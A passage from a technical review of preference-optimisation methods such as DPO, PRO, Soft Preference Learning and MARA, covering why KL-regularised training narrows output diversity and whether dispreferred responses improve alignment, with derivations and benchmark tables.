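- Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, mixes the reference model into the dispreferred term. For a single pair, this keeps the preferred response above a fixed share of its reference probability as long as the loss keeps falling.
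- Mao and colleagues use a loss whose push on a dispreferred token fades as the token becomes less likely. It matched the best alternatives on chat benchmarks and did less damage to reasoning.
- Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, change the optimiser instead, computing each gradient after a small perturbation of the output layer, and report better benchmark results on three models.

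### Repair by anchoring absolute probabilities

Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls each response's log-ratio towards a fixed target. When $\beta = 0.1$, the target is +5 for preferred responses and −5 for dispreferred ones. In the table above, this term raised the probability of preferred responses without any gating.

Guo and colleagues take a more general approach with PRO, which they also tested on mostly negative examples. They found that the DPO loss contains a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and PRO restores that penalty. Standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pair, so it stays the same when both responses lose the same amount of log-probability and does nothing to prevent the drop.

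Computing the full penalty would mean going through every possible response. PRO instead groups all the unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. It then compares each labelled response with this group and with the other labelled responses. In the opening example, the preferred response has fallen by 5 relative to the reference model while the group has hardly changed, so PRO penalises the fall.

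Guo and colleagues proved that if the penalty is strong enough, the loss has an optimum with well-defined probabilities. At that optimum, the group's probability is $C$ times its reference value. The multiple is higher than $C$ for preferred responses and lower than $C$ for dispreferred ones. With a single pair, the preferred response must end up more likely than it started, because it has the largest multiple. If that multiple were below one, every probability would fall and they could not sum to one.

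In practice, PRO raised the preferred responses' probabilities. It also kept answer length and win rate steady on Pythia-6.9B, while DPO's answers became much longer and lost more often. The table gives results for Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, with the best $\beta$ for each method. Higher is better throughout.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled wins, % | MT-Bench score | IFEval (following instructions) | ARC (science questions) |
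|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 61.77 |
| KTO | 17.39 | 5.98 | 25.69 | 55.38 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.21 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 61.26 |
| PRO, single labels | 20.46 | 6.06 | 30.13 | 59.81 |

Li and colleagues anchor the hidden embeddings instead. They exclude the shared shift from the negative part of the loss and penalise either its size or its effect on the logits. In four models given up to three times the usual training, no token received more than 20% of the removed probability, and the models still ranked 94% to 96% of unseen pairs correctly.

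PRO's anchor does little to preserve diversity. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish between responses within the unlabelled group. Any exact wording of a long answer is extremely unlikely, so this group holds nearly all the probability before and after training. Fixing the group's total therefore doesn't stop the policy from concentrating on a few responses within it, even while the preferred response gains probability.

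## Why the training objective itself favours a few outputs

RLHF and DPO both train a model towards a particular distribution over responses, and at the settings developers normally use, that distribution is narrow. The trained model would therefore probably give less varied answers than the reference model even if the method handled dispreferred responses perfectly and redistributed all the probability it removed from them as the objective specifies.

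### The distribution that training aims for

DPO's derivation starts from the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. To see why that policy is the best one, write the reward as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and combine it with the log-probabilities in the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

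Let $Z(x)$ be the sum of the numerator over all responses, and let $\pi^*$ be the numerator divided by $Z(x)$, which makes it a proper distribution. The right-hand side then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. Training with a KL penalty therefore means matching the policy to a target distribution proportional to the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

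GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the target by comparing two responses at a time, which cancels $Z(x)$:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

A difference in reward thus has an exponential effect on the odds, and a small $\beta$ magnifies it.

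### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the first response by $1.5^{10}$, about 58, so the optimal policy gives it 98% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives it 60% of the time, matching the raters.

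The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the favoured response for other majorities and values of $\beta$.

| Raters who prefer it | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Comparing the reward gain with the KL penalty explains the jump. Always giving the first response, rather than each half the time, raises the average reward by 0.20. The KL divergence of that policy is $\ln 2$, so the penalty is 0.07 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.69 when $\beta = 1$. At the lower setting, the reward gain from near-total repetition outweighs the penalty.

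In this example, the effective number of responses (the exponential of the entropy) falls from 2 to 1.09, even though the reward model measures the raters' preferences exactly and neither response is bad.

A KL penalty gives only a weak guarantee against collapse. The optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model might produce, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that this prevents collapse. But that probability can be tiny. With $\beta = 0.01$, the response that 40% of raters preferred would appear about once in $4 \times 10^{17}$ samples.

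### Majority amplification

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule. If a share $p$ of raters prefers response $y$ to the alternative, the optimal policy for both RLHF and DPO satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

If a reward model fits the raters perfectly, then $p = e^{r(y)}/(e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')})$. The denominator is the same for both responses, so $e^{r/\beta}$ is proportional to $p^{1/\beta}$, and substituting this into the optimum gives the rule. Slocum and colleagues say $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent on the raters' shares is between 10 and 100.

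A similar rule holds for more than two options if an extended Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, with each option's share being the proportion of people who like it best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If the reference model gave all four equal probability, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would give the most popular one a probability above 99.99%.

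Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues think much of that is random error. When disagreement is random error, amplifying the majority works like taking a vote and gives cleaner answers than copying the raters' mistakes. When it reflects different values or equally good phrasings, amplifying the majority discards answers worth keeping. It can also hurt problem-solving. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another, the policy will almost always try the first, even on a problem that needs the second.

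Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and says that the penalty opposes the collapse. The second explanation fits the formula better, because removing the penalty altogether leaves a policy that gives only the highest-reward response, even if a majority of just 51% preferred it. The problem with the penalty is instead that one coefficient controls two different things.

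### Soft Preference Learning

Those two things appear when the penalty is split into its parts:

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ penalises responses that the reference model finds unlikely, which mostly keeps the text fluent. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy its own coefficient $\alpha$. The optimum becomes

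$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ recovers RLHF and DPO. With $\alpha = 1$ the raters' shares are no longer raised to a power, although the reference model still has some influence. In the 60% example with $\beta = 0.1$, the favoured response gets 98% at $\alpha = 0.1$, 88% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 60% at $\alpha = 1$.

In SPL, the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole responses, flattening their distribution without changing their ranking by probability. Ordinary temperature acts on each token, so errors accumulate over a response. If a higher temperature gave a 0.5% chance of a nonsensical token at each step, 78% of 300-token responses would contain at least one.

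Slocum and colleagues tested SPL by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on the Anthropic data with $\beta = 0.1$. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with token-level temperature in all nine combinations, and it beat every sampling method they tried in six of them. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4, its stories varied more but sometimes broke down into fragments of code, while SPL at a ratio of 2 produced varied names with far fewer such errors. But quality fell as the ratio rose, and the best settings lay between DPO's and full proportionality.

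The results on mathematics were mixed. The team trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and drew 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and MATH. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, when one correct solution among the 128 was enough, SPL beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher token temperature by 4%. SPL needed 84 samples to match DPO with 128. The hard problems were only a subset of the 200, so the 4% margin is uncertain.

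SPL also has a version that trains directly on pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPL}} = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This loss still pushes the dispreferred response down as hard as it pushes the preferred one up, so variety can recover without removing the negative gradient. However, a larger $\alpha$ also makes the push fade at a smaller gap between the responses, so some of the benefit may come from pushing dispreferred responses down less.

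### Preference collapse

Setting $\beta = 1$ matched the raters in the 60% example only because the reference model was equally likely to give either response. Suppose it gives the first response 90% of the time, while 80% of raters prefer the second. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of the first response are $(0.9 \times 0.2)/(0.1 \times 0.8) = 2.25$, so the optimal policy gives it 69% of the time, although only 20% of raters prefer it.

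Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model gives one of two responses nearly all the probability, the trained policy does too, even with a perfect reward model, so it doesn't reflect the preferences of raters who favour the other response. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the reference model's influence but amplifies the majority's preference.

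The optimal policy can strongly favour one response even when the reference model already matches the raters. If the reference model gives the first response 60% of the time and 60% of raters prefer that response, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives it 99% of the time. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under fairly mild assumptions, training with such a loss can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference model was poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal.

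Xiao and colleagues derived the penalty that would make a policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. Apart from constants, it is just the entropy with a coefficient of 1, which corresponds to SPL with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. This penalty failed when used directly, raising the perplexity of OPT-1.3B (a measure of how unpredictable its text is) to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Almost every possible string of tokens is meaningless, and without the reference model, little prevents the policy from producing such strings.

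A second version applied the entropy term only where the reference model's probability was above a threshold and kept a KL-type penalty elsewhere. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. But on Llama-2-7B the better-matched model had lower entropy than the ordinary one (0.79 compared with 1.05), so matching preferences more closely does not guarantee more varied text.

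The experiments also give reason to doubt that RLHF caused the collapse they measured. The ordinary Llama model stayed very close to its reference model, with a reported KL divergence of 0.01, and the reference model already gave most pairs of responses very lopsided probabilities. Xiao and colleagues suspect this comes from differences in length, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. One exact wording can be millions of times less likely than another even if the model favours neither opinion.

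### When several answers are equally good

Majority amplification occurs only when rewards differ. In mathematics and other checkable tasks, every correct answer usually gets the same reward, so the second term in GX-Chen and colleagues' formula is zero. The optimum keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model gives one valid method 99 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Such training removes mistakes without favouring the rarer method.

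Learned reward models are unlikely to give two responses exactly the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. Small errors in a reward model can therefore make the policy consistently favour certain responses.

Some researchers have hoped to preserve variety by reversing the divergence. Minimising the usual "reverse" KL divergence has a reputation for mode-seeking, or settling on one peak of a target, an idea that some researchers also use to explain gains in quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts it with the forward divergence, which tends to spread probability over every peak. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast holds when a model is too simple to represent the target, and that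 using the forward divergence as a penalty changes the target itself:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the 60% example, this gives the favoured response 89% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.01$. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the probability left for lower-reward strategies is at most proportional to $\beta$ divided by the reward gap. The optimum therefore still narrows under the forward penalty, but more gradually. Li et al. (2026) are more optimistic in *The Choice of Divergence*, calling the right divergence a powerful tool for keeping reasoning models diverse. The calculation is consistent with that view at moderate values of $\beta$.

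GX-Chen and colleagues prefer to change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good response $z$ that the reference model finds most likely and gives every other good response $y$ the reward

$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum.

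### Raters' taste for typical text

The assumption that equally good answers get equal rewards may also fail in a systematic way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar, predictable text, a habit they call typicality bias. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that a base model finds likely:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

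Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \tau/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

For responses of equal quality, only the first factor matters, and any positive $\tau$ sharpens it. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time. With $\tau = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 1.5, so the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^{1.5}$, or about 1.84, and the more typical joke gets 65%. The objective magnifies the bias in the labels further when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\beta = 0.01$, the exponent is 6 and the more typical joke gets 92%.

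To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The responses in each pair had the same correctness score, but raters still found the more typical one more helpful. The estimated $\tau$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

The effect is clear in the data, but part of $\tau$ may reflect real quality, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for the optimum, because they relate helpfulness ratings to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

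Zhang and colleagues also found that trained models retain much of their variety. Asking a model for several responses with their probabilities, instead of a single response, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The narrowing therefore affects a model's default outputs more than the range it can produce.

### How far real training goes

Developers rarely train all the way to the optimum. Xiao and colleagues state that it assumes the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. A run that stops early behaves more like one with a larger $\beta$. In the 60% example, if training covered half the distance in log-odds, the favoured response would get 88% instead of 98%. In Xiao and colleagues' runs on Llama-2-7B, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 reduced the entropy, which is consistent with the theory, but only from 1.05 to 0.92.

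GX-Chen and colleagues' test on creative requests suggests something similar. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, with RLOO (a close relative of REINFORCE), and with RLOO plus MARA. In the table, quality is the score from a reward model not used in training, and the last column counts responses that differ in substance.

| Model | Quality | Distinct n-grams | Diversity of meaning | Distinct responses |
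|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary training lowered diversity of meaning by about an eighth and hardly changed the number of distinct responses, so diversity was far from collapsing. MARA increased the number of distinct responses, especially with the forward penalty, but did not restore diversity of meaning.

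In practice, outputs can be even less diverse than they would be at the optimum. The optimum assumes a reliable reward for every possible response, but DPO tends to treat a single recorded comparison as a unanimous preference, which is the problem IPO was designed to fix.

Collecting more comparisons would correct that error but not the amplification, because the target stays narrow even when the reward is known exactly. The target of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) isn't inherently narrow, though SFT can still narrow a model when its examples are few or all alike. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that as SFT brings a model closer to the distribution behind its examples, the model's diversity must approach that of the examples. They fine-tuned four models on answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of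 the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents did. With enough examples, the ratio for all four came close to 1.

### Separating the objective from the negative examples

A drop in diversity after DPO is therefore weak evidence against negative examples. In the 60% example, the probability of the less popular response falls from 50% to 2% at the objective's optimum. A method that only raised the favoured response would lower the other just as far if it reached the same optimum, because the two probabilities sum to one.

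Responses with equal rewards offer a clearer test, because the optimum preserves the ratio of their probabilities. In the earlier four-output example of the squeezing effect, pushing down D raised the ratio of A to B from 1.67 to 2.03. If A and B had equal rewards, the objective would not explain that change. Typicality bias could produce the same shift in human-labelled data, so the test works best when a program assigns the rewards.

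GX-Chen and colleagues ran such a test by rewarding Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2". Across a range of $\beta$ values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. That answer was usually "1", which the original model favoured. The optimum would have kept both answers in their original proportions, and the MARA runs kept more of both.

The extra narrowing in that test came from the course of training, but the penalties on wrong answers didn't necessarily cause it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses an idealised model with no KL penalty, in which each type of solution has its own logit. All correct solutions earn the same reward, yet the most common one eventually takes all the probability. Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 goes to wrong answers. The expected policy-gradient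 update raises their logits by 0.16 and 0.08 times the step size, because the policy samples the first solution twice as often.

As with REINFORCE, the expected update would be the same if training only pushed correct answers up, so answers that are more likely early in training can pull further ahead of the others without any explicit negative gradient. To measure what negative examples add, researchers need to compare runs with the same rewards, prompts and starting model that differ only in whether they push wrong answers down.

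## Whether dispreferred responses improve alignment

The natural way to test whether dispreferred responses help is to compare DPO on the full pairs with SFT on the preferred responses alone. If DPO produces a more helpful or less harmful model, the dispreferred responses probably contributed. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because DPO also adds a reference model and often uses a lower learning rate.

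### When good responses are rare

Tajwar and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2024. They began with a bandit problem, a choice task in which every possible answer has a known reward. Each answer was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. They tested one version in which the reference policy rarely produced the best answers, and another in which the best answers were close to the ones it produced most often.

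The cleanest test started with best-of-N training, which is SFT on the highest-scoring of several samples, and added a term that lowers the probability of dispreferred answers. The added term improved results and brought them close to IPO's, both when the reference policy already favoured good answers and when it didn't. Negative gradients helped less in the first case. In a simpler problem with one-token answers, best-of-N without the added term even beat IPO when the reference policy already favoured good answers.

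Experiments with language models and length-based rewards showed the same pattern. When the shortest response was best, DPO shortened the model's output far more than SFT on the preferred responses did. When the average length in the dataset was best, the two methods did about equally well. In a third setting, most training responses were much shorter than the reference model's own, and DPO again did clearly better.

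Tajwar and colleagues then trained Pythia-1.4B on pairs from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. DPO raised the score from a separate reward model more than SFT did on both datasets. On-policy sampling helped independently of the negative gradient. In the length experiments, DPO on pairs drawn from the current policy learned faster and reached a better final result than ordinary DPO, reinforcement learning or on-policy supervised training. They advise that supervised training on a fixed dataset can be enough when the reference model already tends to give high-reward responses.

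### The mode-seeking explanation

SFT can fall short when good responses are rare. Suppose the reference model gives an ideal response one time in ten, and developers build each pair from two of its samples, preferring the ideal response whenever it appears. The preferred response is then ideal in 19% of pairs, so SFT that copies the preferred responses perfectly gives the ideal response 19% of the time. Sampling new pairs from that model and repeating the process raises the figure to 34%, which is the benefit of on-policy data. DPO's optimum gives the ideal response every time, because that response never loses a comparison.

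Tajwar and colleagues explain this using forward and reverse KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward divergence, which pushes the model to cover every good response, while on-policy reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, which is mode-seeking. Offline methods such as DPO don't minimise the reverse divergence, but they behave similarly because they shift probability in much the same way as the squeezing effect.

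A model that quickly concentrates probability on a few good responses improves its average quality sooner than one that spreads probability over all the good ones. On this account, that concentration causes some of the gain in quality and some of the loss of variety.

The accompanying proof is narrower than the explanation. It shows that for any model there is some dataset on which a negative gradient widens the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses at least as fast as positive training alone. The preferred response also ends up more probable only if the gradients of the two responses do not, on average, point in similar directions. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that ordinary data often violates this condition.

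In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, preferred responses became less likely with Pythia-1.4B but more likely with Mistral-7B, whose training pairs contained more distinct responses.

### Learning from two weak responses

The strongest case for negative examples comes from data that harms a model when it trains without them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair even when both responses are worse than what it already writes. They removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

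| Starting model | Before training | SFT on preferred responses | DPO on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Both kinds of training used the same preferred responses. On the larger model, DPO gained only 0.6 points over the starting point, so most of its lead comes from avoiding the damage caused by imitating weak text.

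In a control experiment, training the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. Generic effects of DPO training therefore don't explain the gain.

An experiment with bold headings isolates the mechanism. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

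| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO with 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the example, while DPO moved it in the direction from the worse response to the better one. The pair didn't specify how far to go in that direction, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO can take a model beyond its training examples for the same reason that it tends to overshoot.

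Geng and colleagues also tested the idea at the scale of a full training recipe. Starting from the open model Tülu-3-8B-SFT, they labeled Qwen 2.5 3B's answers as preferred over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's without checking which were better. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o ratings that cost about $10,000, gave 63.0. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the preferred responses also beat SFT on answers from a 72B model, although further SFT may have had less to add because the starting model had already been through SFT on strong data.

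The theoretical explanation uses logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each weak teacher's labels combine some correct information with errors. Subtracting the worse teacher's signal from the better one's leaves a direction that points, on balance, towards the truth. In high dimensions, the remaining errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own errors, so they do little harm unless training continues too long.

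Developers have since adopted the method. *Olmo 3*'s Think models, for example, learn to prefer reasoning by Qwen3-32B to reasoning by the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning brought larger improvements after this DPO stage than directly after SFT.

### When the preferred responses are already good

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reach a less favourable conclusion about dispreferred responses in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they used a reward model to rank five responses, then varied either the preferred or the dispreferred response while holding the other fixed. The table also includes a separate experiment from the same paper, which used SFT on the best responses. AlpacaEval 2 uses a model to judge between chat answers, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common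 misconceptions.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on best | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, best over medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| DPO, best over low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
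| DPO, high over worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| DPO, medium over worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Improving the preferred response changed the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, compared with only 2.9 for worsening the dispreferred one. In another test with identical preferred responses, a wider quality gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, worse dispreferred responses had no consistent effect.

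SFT accounts for nearly all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval, which supports Pan and colleagues' view. But the best DPO run beat SFT by 3 to 5 points on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, so the dispreferred responses seem to have helped with knowledge, instruction-following and truthfulness. That inference relies on comparing two experiments whose training settings may have differed.

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO nearly reduces to SFT when the preferred responses are fixed and the dispreferred ones are fresh samples from the current policy. The reason is again that penalising every sample equally has no effect on average:

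$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

DPO's weights are nearly equal when $\beta$ is small, so the negative half of the update mostly cancels. In one test, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for SFT. The result doesn't contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who used a reward model to pick the worse of several samples. Samples penalised regardless of quality carry no information about which responses are bad.

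A harder conflict concerns whether DPO can exceed its preferred responses. Pan and colleagues argue that their quality sets a ceiling, and derive DPO's optimum for preferred and dispreferred responses drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the dispreferred responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the optimum is $\pi_w$, and the ceiling holds. At the more common $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, so the optimum goes well beyond the preferred responses in whatever way they differ from the dispreferred ones, as happened with the bold headings.

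The two groups still disagree about how much improving the preferred responses helps. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit once those responses matched the starting model's level. The benchmarks explain part of the difference, since Pan and colleagues' GSM8K scores barely changed either. But Geng and colleagues' weak pairs also beat the Tülu data on AlpacaEval, 36.1 to 32.8, although GPT-4o rated the weak pairs' preferred responses lower. Pan and colleagues' low-quality responses may have fallen below the starting model's level, where Geng and colleagues also saw smaller gains. The groups measured quality on different scales, so their results don't settle whether this explains the disagreement.

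### Removing half of the loss partway through

The value of the negative half of the update may also depend on the stage of training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took answers from a fully trained DPO model and measured, at each of its earlier checkpoints, whether the positive and negative halves of the update moved the model towards those answers.

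When Pythia-2.8B was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, learning from preferred responses accounted for most of the improvement on held-out prompts from the same dataset. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, learning from preferred responses helped early in training while learning from dispreferred responses hurt, and later these effects reversed. This suggests that dispreferred responses may help DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts.

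Movement away from the final answers could either interfere with training or usefully restrain it. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the negative half early in one run and the positive half late in another, when each was pulling the model away from those answers. Both changes lowered the win rate, so the half that was removed appears to have been useful in each case.

They also designed a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the positive half to the negative half, and it beat standard DPO on AlpacaEval with three models. This result partly conflicts with the previous one, because the schedule also weakens the negative half early in training. However, it strengthens the positive half at the same time, which may compensate.

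### Which response to reject

Many developers sample several responses and use the best and worst as a pair. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that this stops working as the number of samples grows. They drew 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and picked seven, including the highest, the lowest and those nearest the mean or one or two standard deviations from it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates when the preferred response was always the highest-scoring one.

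| Dispreferred response | Llama-3-8B after SFT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B after SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

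Within each column, where only the dispreferred response changes, the win rate varies by up to 22 points. Most of that variation comes from pairs whose two responses are too close in quality. Training on pairs with the lowest-scoring response produced the lowest loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.

Their remedy is to pair the highest-scoring of all the samples with the lowest-scoring of five picked at random. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is within the range that worked well for most of the models. With this method, win rates generally rose as the number of samples increased from 5 to 200.

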